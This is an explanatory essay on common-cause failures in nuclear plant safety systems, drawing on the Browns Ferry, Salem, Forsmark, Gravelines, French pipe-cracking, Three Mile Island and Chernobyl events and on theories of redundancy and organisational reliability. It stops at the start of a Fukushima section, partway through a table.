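The control rods worked because they go into the core when they lose power. Removing the decay heat was much harder. The fire had disabled the high-pressure emergency pumps and seven of the 11 relief valves. Operators used the other four to lower the pressure until the condensate pumps, part of the plant's ordinary steam cycle, could push water into the reactor. The water level fell from its normal 5.1 metres above the fuel to about 1.2 metres. When the last four relief valves closed that evening, only the control rod drive pumps were still supplying water.

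The NRC concluded in its 1976 evaluation that adequate cooling was always available. The agency's precursor record supports this with a list of unused options, such as borrowing a control rod drive pump from Unit 2. But for some of these, staff would have had to realign valves by hand or install a short pipe kept nearby. By then, the reactor's safety depended on ordinary equipment and improvisation because both divisions of the emergency cooling system had failed.

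The fire lasted about seven and a half hours, partly because staff were reluctant to use water on electrical cables. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) traces this reluctance to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. By the late 1960s, fire experts favoured water even around electrical equipment, but the commission feared that it would short-circuit backup safety systems and encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide systems instead. This precaution against water damage as a common cause of failure therefore helped prolong the fire, which was another common cause.

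TVA removed the lamp cables from the switchboard controls. It also moved 44 of the 90 conduits that ran alongside trays, coated exposed cables with fire retardant and planned fixed water sprays. While reviewing the plant's fire protection, TVA found that the power cables for all three fire pumps ran through one tunnel, so it decided to add a diesel-driven pump with a separate water source.

An NRC review group recommended combining distance, barriers, electrical isolation and sprinklers to keep redundant equipment independent. In Collins, Levine and colleagues' *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), the group acknowledged that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before. Detailed rules took effect in February 1981, according to NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). They require one train of the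 equipment needed for shutdown to remain free of fire damage. NRC's *Deterministic Fire Protection* lists the permitted ways to protect it:

- a barrier between the trains that resists fire for three hours
- 20 feet (6 metres) between the trains, with fire detectors and automatic suppression
- a one-hour barrier, with fire detectors and automatic suppression

The rules also cover non-safety cables whose damage could stop safety equipment or make it operate wrongly, as damage to the lamp cables did. In most of 18 fire tests that the US industry sponsored in 2001, burning cables made at least one device operate when it should not have.

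The NRC states that no fire has challenged safe shutdown since these requirements took effect, although it has exempted many plants that could not meet the 20-foot separation. A 1989 study by Sandia National Laboratories found that the changes had cut core damage frequency by a factor of ten at some plants. But fire remains a large part of the risk. In later plant-by-plant analyses, most operators estimated the frequency of core damage from fire at between one in a million and one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and at some plants the estimate exceeded that for all internal failures.

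### Maintenance: the Salem trip breakers

Distance and fire barriers do not protect against a mistake that a maintenance crew makes on both trains. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, poor maintenance disabled the automatic shutdown system, one of the most important safety systems in any reactor.

Salem's control rods hung above the core as long as their drive mechanisms had power. That power passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage device released a latch when its coil lost power, and a separate shunt coil opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic shutdown signal used only the undervoltage device, while the operators' manual switch used both.

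On 22 February 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power when the plant lost an electrical board. Water levels in the steam generators fell, and the protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, operators who had seen the levels falling shut down the reactor by hand. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* reports that investigators concentrated on the reasons for the manual shutdown and missed the failure of the automatic one.

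The plant restarted, and on 25 February the same thing happened at 12% power. This time about 25 seconds passed before operators shut down the reactor. The staff discovered only afterwards that the breakers had also failed three days earlier.

The latches in both undervoltage devices had stuck. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, a critical account from an advocacy group, adds that the breakers had failed periodically, most recently on 9 January. Workers then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the breakers stick.

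According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the NRC and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, had already received reports of similar failures elsewhere, in which one breaker of a pair did not open. In those cases the other breaker was enough to shut down the reactor. A weakness of redundancy is that a successful shutdown makes it easy to treat the failed breaker as an isolated fault.

The manual switch hid the problem in a similar way. It energised the shunt coil, which opened the breaker even if the undervoltage latch had stuck, so a successful manual shutdown was no evidence that an automatic one would work.

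The NRC later analysed both events as precursors, meaning events that could have led to severe reactor damage if further failures had occurred. In its standard model, the NRC assumed that one breaker would fail on 1.5 of every 1,000 demands and that, when it did, the second would also fail 19% of the time. These rates give about 280 double failures per million demands, compared with about two per million if the breakers failed independently.

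For the Salem events, the analysts treated both breakers as failed and assumed that operators would fail to shut down the reactor manually one time in ten. In that case, the reactor would keep producing heat from fission while losing cooling. The analysis gave a core damage probability of 0.0023, or about one in 430, for each event. This estimate is probably too high, because the model did not fully account for the reactor's low power. It also depends heavily on the assumption about the operators, who were the main remaining protection.

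Salem replaced the undervoltage devices and rewired the automatic signal to energise the shunt coils as well. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* describes the owner's proposal to test each undervoltage coil every 31 days with a simulated automatic signal, which would exercise the part that manual shutdowns had bypassed. Before the end of February, the NRC ordered breaker checks at every operating US pressurised-water reactor. In response to the NRC's demands, NUTAC, an industry committee, also developed a programme that US utilities set up to share manufacturers' technical information.

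An NRC task force went further and recommended that Westinghouse reactors add a shutdown system of a different design. At a meeting of an NRC advisory committee, W. Kerr asked how this would address the problem, since the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management. The shunt coils worked on both days, which is evidence that a second mechanism helps. But the same crew would maintain the new system, and if they neglected both, the difference in design might not be enough.

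### Electrical design: Forsmark

At Browns Ferry and Salem, workers made mistakes on or near the safety equipment. At Forsmark 1 in Sweden, an electrical disturbance from outside the plant reached all four safety trains through their normal supply wiring.

On 25 July 2006, maintenance work in the grid operator's switchyard caused a short circuit. The voltage on the plant's internal network dropped and then, when the plant disconnected from the grid, rose to about 120% of normal for around a second.

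Each train had an uninterruptible power supply for its controls and instruments. In such a unit, a rectifier converts alternating current to direct current and keeps a battery charged, and an inverter converts the direct current back to alternating current. If the normal supply fails, the battery feeds the inverter and the instruments keep running without interruption. At Forsmark, the surge passed through the rectifiers, and the inverters in two of the four trains shut down automatically to avoid damage. The batteries in those trains were intact but could no longer power the equipment that needed alternating current.

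This led to a second failure, in which two of the four emergency diesel generators ran without powering anything. All four had started, but a generator could connect to its switchboard only after a control circuit had confirmed its speed, and in the two affected trains that circuit took its power from the failed supply. The control room also lost many of its displays.

The reactor shut down, and the two remaining trains provided enough cooling. After about 22 minutes, operators manually connected the dead switchboards to another power source.

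The event was both a common-cause failure and a cascade, because the surge directly disabled two power supplies and each of those failures then disabled a diesel generator. A list of the plant's backup power sources would have shown batteries and generators as separate protections, although the generators could not serve as backups without the battery-backed supply.

Tests had not revealed the weakness because they simulated a loss of voltage, which the equipment handled well, but not a dip followed by a surge. The designers also had not coordinated the protective settings to make the rectifier disconnect before the inverter.

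A former construction manager at the plant's owner said that only luck had prevented a meltdown. The Swedish regulator rejected this, correctly pointing out that two trains were sufficient and had worked. But the critic had a point about the safety margin, because the four power supplies had essentially the same design and nothing in the plant ensured that two of them would survive. If all four had switched off, operators would have had to restore power by hand with very few working instruments.

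Forsmark changed the protective settings and the power supply for the generators' speed measurement. Other Swedish reactors with similar equipment also stopped for checks. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up an international group to study how grid disturbances spread into plants, because engineers elsewhere had bought and tested power supplies in similar ways.

Shared electrical weaknesses can emerge without a grid fault. In 2018, the NRC set out corrective actions for a weakness in the voltage regulators of all the emergency generators at the Catawba plant in the United States, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The actions included changing the design and replacing vulnerable parts at least every 18 months.

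### Water intake: Gravelines

The Gravelines plant on France's northern coast has six reactors of about 900 megawatts each, which draw cooling water from the North Sea. Late on 10 August 2025, a mass of jellyfish clogged the rotating drums that filter the water at the pumping stations. Units 2, 3 and 4 shut down automatically before midnight, and Unit 6 followed early the next morning. Units 1 and 5 were already closed for maintenance, so the whole plant stopped producing electricity.

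The reactors had separate pumps and filters, but all of them drew water from the same sea. Testing a filter in ordinary water shows that the drum turns and the spray cleans it, but gives little indication of how the filter will perform when several tonnes of jellyfish arrive in an hour. Jellyfish had already disrupted the same plant in 1993.

EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's nuclear plants, reported no effect on safety. This is plausible because most of the intake water cools the steam leaving the turbines. Once a reactor has shut down, removing its decay heat takes only a few per cent of the normal flow. A partly blocked intake can therefore stop a plant from generating while still supplying enough water to keep the fuel cool.

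A worse blockage can affect the safety pumps too. In December 2009, a mass of river plants cut off the cooling water for the safety systems of a reactor at Cruas, in southern France. Operators used water stored on site to absorb the reactor's heat for about ten hours while staff cleared the intake.

At Gravelines, EDF cleaned the filters and restarted the reactors over the following days, but this left the plant just as exposed to the next swarm of jellyfish. Finer screens may not help, because they catch more material and clog sooner. More useful measures include detecting a swarm offshore, reducing the intake flow before it arrives, and keeping a reserve of water that does not come through the intake.

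The jellyfish both caused the shutdowns and threatened the water supply needed afterwards, so this is the kind of event that Wishart and colleagues want analysts to model separately.

### Design across a fleet: cracked pipes in France

EDF operated 56 reactors in 2021, nearly all built to a few standard designs. That autumn, a ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1, one of its newest and largest reactors, found signs of cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water. Because these pipes connect to the reactor's main cooling circuit, a break could let coolant escape and also disable part of the system that replaces it.

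The cause was stress corrosion, in which tension and a corrosive environment together crack a metal. In December 2021, EDF shut down Civaux 2 and the two Chooz reactors, which are of the same series. It soon found similar cracking at Penly 1, which is from a different series. By the spring of 2022, 12 reactors were out of service for related inspections or repairs.

French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest for more than 30 years. Cracking caused part of the drop, but the pandemic had also pushed a lot of maintenance into 2022. The drop came when gas was scarce because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and France became a net importer of electricity over the year for the first time in decades.

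Earlier inspections had missed the cracks largely because engineers did not expect stress corrosion in this kind of stainless steel under these conditions. The ultrasonic checks were meant to find fatigue damage from repeated heating and cooling instead. When EDF reviewed old recordings, it found signals that needed further examination.

The investigation pointed to the layout of the pipes. In the newer reactor series, the layout allowed hot and cooler water to form layers, which put extra stress on some welds. The older 900-megawatt reactors had a different layout and were much less affected. French reactors as a whole were therefore too broad a group for predicting where cracks would appear.

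Pipe layout was also an incomplete guide to where cracks would form. In early 2023, EDF reported one of the deepest cracks, at Penly 1, which extended 23 millimetres into a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick. Engineers had considered that line less susceptible, but builders had repaired the weld during construction. The repair, which the standard drawings did not show, probably caused the crack by leaving extra stress in the metal.

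None of the cracks led to a pipe break, and the affected reactors could still shut down and remove their heat. EDF replaced vulnerable sections of pipe, concentrating on the 16 reactors of the two most susceptible series. It also developed ultrasonic methods to measure crack depth and extended inspections to the rest of the fleet.

The cracks had grown slowly over years, at different rates in different reactors. The shutdowns coincided because, after the discovery, EDF could not assume that the other reactors of the same design were sound. The effect on the electricity supply was much like that of a common-cause failure, even though most of the reactors had been working normally when EDF stopped them.

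### The trade-off in standardisation

A flaw in a standard design can put every reactor built to it in doubt at once, so the French experience is often used as an argument against standardisation. But standardisation also helps engineers find and fix the flaw. After EDF found cracks at Civaux, it knew which other reactors had the same pipe layout, and a repair that worked on one could work on the rest.

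The benefit can be large. Suppose a flaw produces a noticeable warning once in every 100 years of a reactor's operation. A fleet of 50 identical reactors would see a warning about every two years on average. If the country had instead built ten designs with five reactors each, the owners of the flawed design would wait about 20 years. They would then have only five reactors to inspect, but the other nine designs might have unnoticed flaws of their own.

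This benefit depends on the flaw producing a warning and on somebody acting on it. Stress corrosion usually gives inspectors time because cracks grow slowly. At Salem, breakers of the same type had previously failed one at a time, and regulators and the manufacturer had the reports, but nobody fixed the problem before both breakers stuck. The Forsmark power supplies worked normally, with no warning, until a surge exposed the weakness in all four trains within about a second.

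Builders of small modular reactors face this trade-off on a larger scale, since many plan to make identical units in factories. Nuclear Engineering International notes that their greater use of off-the-shelf equipment should let them quickly apply operating experience from elsewhere. It also cautions that familiar components still need maintenance, as the record of diesel generators shows.

Standardisation is easier to justify between plants than within one, because a grid surge or jellyfish swarm often affects identical safety trains in the same plant but seldom affects identical reactors at distant sites on the same day. A country can therefore build many plants to one design in which the trains differ from one another. Each site would need more kinds of spare parts and more training, but a flaw in one type of pump or power supply would be less likely to disable the whole safety system.

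## Operators and organisations as a shared weakness: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Two safety trains with different pumps and power supplies usually share the same operators, maintenance crew and training. One mistaken belief can therefore lead operators to disable equipment that has nothing else in common. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators cut back a working emergency cooling system because they thought the reactor had too much water. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to keep a reactor running for a test, which left it in a state where pressing the shutdown button could increase the power. In both cases, engineers elsewhere in the industry already knew about the danger.

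### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor made by the US company Babcock & Wilcox. Its pumps pushed hot water through the core at a pressure high enough to prevent boiling. That water carried heat to two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. The pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam, kept the reactor's pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high, and operators could close a separate block valve if the relief valve leaked.

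Early on 28 March 1979, workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater when the main feedwater pumps stopped.

| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 4:00 am) | The turbine stops. Emergency feedwater pumps start, but closed valves block their water. |
| 3 seconds | Pressure rises in the reactor, and the relief valve opens. |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically. |
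| 13 seconds | The control system signals the relief valve to close. It sticks open. |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection, part of the emergency cooling system, starts automatically. |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and reduce the flow from the other. |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them. |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators switch off the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because the water contains so much steam. |
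| About 2 hours 20 minutes | Operators close the block valve, which stops the leak. |
| Nearly 16 hours | Operators restart a main coolant pump and restore a steady flow through the core. |

The plant had three emergency feedwater pumps, two electric and one driven by steam. Maintenance staff had probably left a valve closed on each of the two lines to the steam generators after a test two days earlier, so none of the pumps could deliver water. Physics Today reported that running the plant with these valves closed violated its licence. Two lights in the control room showed the problem. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The presidential commission concluded that the eight-minute delay in supplying water had little direct effect on the core. But it distracted the operators when they most needed to notice the relief valve.

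The relief valve also had a light that was on only while the control system supplied power to open the valve. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light only showed that the valve had received the command to close. A thermometer on the discharge pipe gave a high reading, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the crew had got used to high readings there.

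Cutting back the injection did the most harm. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser. This normally works, but the leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As steam escaped, the pressure fell until water boiled in the rest of the system, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser. The gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators reduced the injection because their training had stressed never letting the pressuriser fill completely, since without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure.

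If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have stayed covered. Instead, about half of it melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

The injection system had spare pumps, and they all worked. A fourth or fifth pump would have made no difference, because the operators would have turned it down for the same reason. Risk assessments of the period were poorly suited to finding this kind of failure because they mostly considered whether operators would fail to do something necessary, and seldom whether they would stop working equipment.

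### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. On 24 September 1977, the reactor lost feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose and the operators cut back the injection. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed the block valve. The reactor was new and had been running at only 9% power, so it had little decay heat and the fuel was not damaged.

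Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company warn its customers. Devanney describes what followed in *A Little Background*. The department responsible for operator training and procedures dismissed the suggestion, and one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo. He proposed specific conditions for stopping the injection, including a return to normal pressure with the water no hotter than usual.

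Devanney, whose account is scathing, blames a turf war between departments. That seems partly right, but the training department also had reason to ask whether Dunn's rule would fill the pressuriser and damage something else. More than a year after Dunn's memo, the company still had not settled the question or sent out new instructions. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the shift supervisor who had handled the 1977 event recalled working out from a television report that the relief valve had stuck. He said he could not believe that Three Mile Island had not known about Davis-Besse.

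After the accident, US pressurised-water reactors got acoustic monitors on the pipe downstream of the relief valve, according to NRC's *Issue 125*. The monitors detect flow through the pipe, so operators can check whether the valve has closed.

### Calculating dependence between errors

Leaving the feedwater valves closed is the kind of error that plants try to prevent with a second check. The more independent the check is, the more it helps. The standard formulas for estimating this effect come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), which sets out five levels of dependence between successive human errors.

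Suppose a worker who tests the pumps forgets to reopen the valves once in every 100 tests. A second worker then checks the valves, and would overlook a closed one with probability p = 0.01 if the check were independent. The formulas give the probability that the second worker errs when the first has.

| Dependence | Probability of the second error, given the first | With p = 0.01 | Valves left closed per 10,000 tests |
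|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

An analyst chooses the level of dependence by considering whether the same crew performs both tasks, how close together they are in time and place, and whether anything new would prompt the second person to notice the mistake. NRC guidance on SPAR-H, a simplified method for estimating human error, makes this a separate step in the calculation. If a member of the same crew checks the valves a few minutes later, dependence is usually high or complete. A check with high dependence only halves the number of errors, whereas an independent check would remove 99% of them. If the next shift does the check some hours later, dependence might fall to low, which would leave about one-eighth as many errors as high dependence.

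Making the second worker more careful has much less effect. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001 under high dependence, the probability of the second error drops only from 0.505 to 0.5005. The shared part of the risk outweighs the rest, as it does for the third diesel generator in the beta-factor model.

The numbers in these formulas are expert judgements. When p is very small, the formulas give a chance of about 5%, 14% or 50% that a first error leads to a second. They suit pairs of similar tasks, such as setting and checking a valve, better than they suit Three Mile Island, where one wrong belief about the amount of water affected a whole series of decisions. Every operator who looked at the pressuriser gauge got the same misleading information, so asking a colleague was a weak check. The block valve was closed only after a supervisor arrived from outside the shift and looked at the problem afresh.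 Newer methods are meant to model links between errors directly by tracing which actions rely on the same instrument, procedure or understanding of the plant.

### Chernobyl: from the test plan to the explosion

The test at Chernobyl was meant to close a gap in the plant's protection against linked failures. If the plant lost grid power, its diesel generators would need up to a minute to take over. Engineers wanted to find out whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could generate enough electricity to drive the pumps until then. Earlier attempts had failed, so they planned another for 25 April 1986, when Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance.

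Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows through more than 1,600 tubes of fuel in a large block of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons down, which sustains the chain reaction, while the water absorbs some of them. When water turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so in some conditions more steam means more power, which makes more steam. Such a reactor has a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble.

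The plan was to run the test at no less than 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. At 2:00 pm, with the reactor at half power, staff isolated the emergency core cooling system as the test procedure required. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked the plant to keep generating, and staff did not resume reducing power until 11:10 pm. The emergency cooling system stayed isolated the whole time.

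At 12:28 am on 26 April, while operators were switching from one power control system to another, power fell to 30 megawatts. At such low power, xenon, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core, and operators had to pull out more and more control rods to compensate. By about 1:00 am they had raised the power to 200 megawatts and could get it no higher, but they decided to run the test anyway.

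Plant rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods to remain in the core. Later calculations put this reserve at about eight of the reactor's 211 rods just before the test. The operators probably did not know it was so low. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) notes that the computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements, and had become unreliable during the test. The crew also thought of the reserve mainly as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that a low reserve made the void coefficient more positive.

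At 1:23:04 am, operators cut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main coolant pumps drew their power from the turbine and slowed down with it. Less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the chain reaction began to strengthen. At 1:23:40, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, either to end the test as planned or because something looked wrong.

The button started nearly all the rods moving into the core. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section about 4.5 metres long hanging below it. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds the rods strengthened the chain reaction in the bottom of the core. The xenon had left the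 upper and lower parts of the core running almost as separate reactors, so the absorbers coming in at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom.

The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, but the reactor was destroyed well before then. Steam from the bursting fuel tubes lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the core. The space around the core could withstand the rupture of about two tubes, but the rising plate tore the rest apart. The reactor continued to release large amounts of radioactive material for about ten days.

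The shutdown system at Chernobyl was highly redundant in the ordinary sense, because the failure of a few rods would hardly have mattered. But the rods shared a design flaw, and the operators had moved nearly all of them to the position where it had the greatest effect. A single command then triggered the flaw in all of them at once.

### How the blame moved

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident came from an unlikely combination of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, largely accepted this in its first report. Its second report, INSAG-7 (1992), drew on two later Soviet investigations that contradicted much of the original account.

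| The 1986 account | INSAG-7's correction |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed, though it should have. |
| Isolating the emergency cooling system broke the rules. | The chief engineer could authorise it, and had done so. It did not affect the accident. |
| Operators blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, and this signal would have saved it. | Procedures required the block at low power. The signal might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner. |
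| Operators let the reserve of rods fall too low. | They did, but they had no quick way to see it and did not understand the danger. |

The correction about the turbine signal matters for redundancy because an automatic shutdown would have used the same rods as the manual one, with the same graphite sections in the same positions. The blocked signal therefore depended on the part of the plant that was about to fail, even though it looked like a separate protection.

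The designers had known about the rod flaw since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania noticed it. The chief design organisation told other plants and said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. According to the IAEA, the view that the dangerous conditions would never arise seems to have been widespread. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also shown that this type of reactor could become unstable, but the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused that accident. Soviet representatives left the rod flaw out of their initial account in Vienna and acknowledged it a year later, after Western analysts had suggested it.

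INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", mainly because they changed the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned. It also found that pulling the rods out so far would have weakened the shutdown system even without the graphite flaw. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, disputed INSAG's claim that high coolant flow had led to boiling at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but INSAG itself was unsure what started the surge. INSAG argued that the trigger hardly mattered, because a failed pump or a burst fuel tube could have caused much the same accident.

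The shift towards design was right, because a sensible operator could not be expected to guess that the emergency shutdown button might increase the power. But the operators could have stopped the test when the power would not rise, even without knowing about the graphite.

### Perrow's normal accidents

If several people at each plant made reasonable-looking decisions that led to disaster, better training may not be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He placed systems on two scales, complexity and coupling. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor see, and tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, with little chance to intervene. In a system that is both, small failures will eventually combine into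 a large, unforeseen one.

Three Mile Island was his main example. He counted four failures: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and its misleading indicator light. All four had happened within 13 seconds, before the operators could reasonably have noticed any of them. He concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should control a plant that is both complex and tightly coupled. Such a plant needs central control, because an action in one part quickly affects the others. But its operators also need to use their own judgement, because nobody can write a procedure for every combination of failures. An organisation that is good at central control tends to be bad at giving operators that freedom, and the reverse is also true. Where the possible harm was very great, Perrow wanted society to abandon the technology,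 use less of it or redesign it to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

Three Mile Island fits this theory less well than it first appears. The interaction confused the operators, but it could have been foreseen, because Dunn had described the essential sequence a year earlier. The plant's coupling also left the operators time to intervene. For well over an hour, they could have saved the core by closing one valve or turning the injection back up. A defender of Perrow could reply that manufacturers receive many warnings and only learn afterwards which ones mattered. That is a fair general point, but Dunn's memo was unusually specific and included a remedy.

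Chernobyl's decisive weaknesses were known and could be fixed, although the reactor was tightly coupled in its last minute and its low-power behaviour was too complex for an experienced crew to manage. After the accident, engineers added fixed absorbers to the remaining RBMK reactors, changed the fuel, sped up the shutdown system and displayed the rod reserve in the control room. Those reactors then ran for decades without a similar accident. This is stronger evidence for Perrow's advice to redesign dangerous systems than for his claim that the accidents are inevitable.

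The claim of inevitability is also hard to test because the theory gives no rate. One severe accident in ten years and one in 10,000 years would both be consistent with it. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, studies the same features of complex systems but is more confident that people can manage them.

### When redundancy backfires

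Perrow's argument implies that extra safety equipment can add to the complexity that causes accidents. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made a related argument about people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could make the plants less secure, for three reasons.

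The first is common-mode error, in which adding an element also adds a way to defeat the whole system. Any guard might secretly be working for terrorists. If one guard in 1,000 is, and one is enough to let attackers in, the chance that a plant has at least one such guard rises from 0.5% with five guards to about 5% with 50.

Shirking happens when people make less effort because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. Suppose one guard working alone misses 1% of intruders. If two guards each relax enough to miss 10%, the pair still misses 1% even if their errors are independent, and if they relax any further, the pair does worse than the single guard.

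The third reason is overcompensation, in which extra protection makes managers feel safer, so they take greater risks, such as running a plant faster or delaying repairs.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation like this shows that the effects can follow from plausible assumptions, but not how large they are at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added further ways in which a larger force might perform worse, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. This work shows that plants need to think carefully about the number of guards. As Bunn pointed out, it does not prove that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

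Both accidents involved common-mode errors. At Three Mile Island, one maintenance job closed off all three emergency feedwater pumps, and operators reduced the flow from all the injection pumps because of one misunderstanding. At Chernobyl, one decision put most of the control rods in the wrong place. Redundancy failed to help in these cases, but they don't support Sagan's stronger claim that it can do harm, because a plant with a single emergency feedwater pump would have been no safer.

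The evidence for shirking is weaker. Several groups at Babcock & Wilcox could have sent the warning about Davis-Besse, and each may have assumed that it was somebody else's job. But disagreement and unclear responsibility explain the delay about as well. Overconfidence is much clearer at Chernobyl, where the plant ran at half power for hours without its emergency cooling system and the crew assumed that the shutdown button would work. But their confidence seems to have come from trusting one system, not from having several.

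### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with very few serious failures. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied three: the US air traffic control system, the flight decks of Navy aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company whose equipment included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In the resulting paper, La Porte and Consolini (1991) argued that these organisations were far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*.

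The researchers found constant training, close attention to small errors and a willingness to report them. They also offered an answer to Perrow's conflict over authority. A strict hierarchy governs routine work on a carrier, but when the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, sometimes a junior sailor. The hierarchy returns afterwards. An organisation can therefore switch between centralised and decentralised control, provided that everyone has practised the change.

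This research has a selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. A good record is also stronger evidence for some organisations than for others. Air traffic controllers handle thousands of flights a day, so mistakes show up quickly and controllers can learn from them. A nuclear plant may never have a severe accident, even if it is badly run. If a badly run plant had a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage each year, it would still have a 96% chance of getting through 40 years without any. Diablo Canyon's record alone is therefore weak evidence that its organisation was unusually good.

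The two accidents still support the researchers' view that organisations should take small failures seriously. Both followed earlier events that revealed the weakness without causing a disaster, at Davis-Besse 18 months before Three Mile Island and at Ignalina three years before Chernobyl. The organisations that understood the problem had time to act, but in both cases they did not get a usable instruction to the operators.

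It is less clear that an industry can keep up this standard. In 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to spread the lessons of one plant to the others. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island before Chernobyl. Even in the United States, staff at Davis-Besse overlooked signs of severe corrosion in the reactor's lid for years before discovering it in 2002. Japanese regulators left known flood risks unresolved until 2011. The habits the Berkeley researchers described take continual effort, which is harder to justify after a long period without accidents.

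## Flood, loss of power and escalation at Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling-water reactors on the Pacific coast, had the most serious of the flood risks that Japanese regulators left unresolved. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami disabled nearly all its emergency power. The flood was a common cause of failure because the main and spare equipment stood at much the same low level, so the water reached both. Over the next four days the accident became a cascade, as the fuel in three reactors melted and trouble at each reactor made it harder to save the others.

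### The earthquake and the flood

Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2:46 pm. Units 4, 5 and 6 had stopped for maintenance, and all of Unit 4's fuel was in a storage pool. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered the control rods, which stopped fission in the three running reactors.

The earthquake also damaged power lines, substations and the plant's switchyard. Several lines fed the plant, but they came from only two stations, and both stations failed, according to the Japanese parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). A backup line from another company could not supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match.

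Emergency diesel generators started at all six units. The IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, by about 180 experts from 42 countries, found that the plant had until then responded much as its designers intended.

The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls held it back because their design height was 5.5 metres. The second wave came about ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres. The ground was 10 metres above sea level around Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres around Units 5 and 6, so the water flooded both areas.

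| Equipment | Position | Effect of the flood |
|---|---|---|
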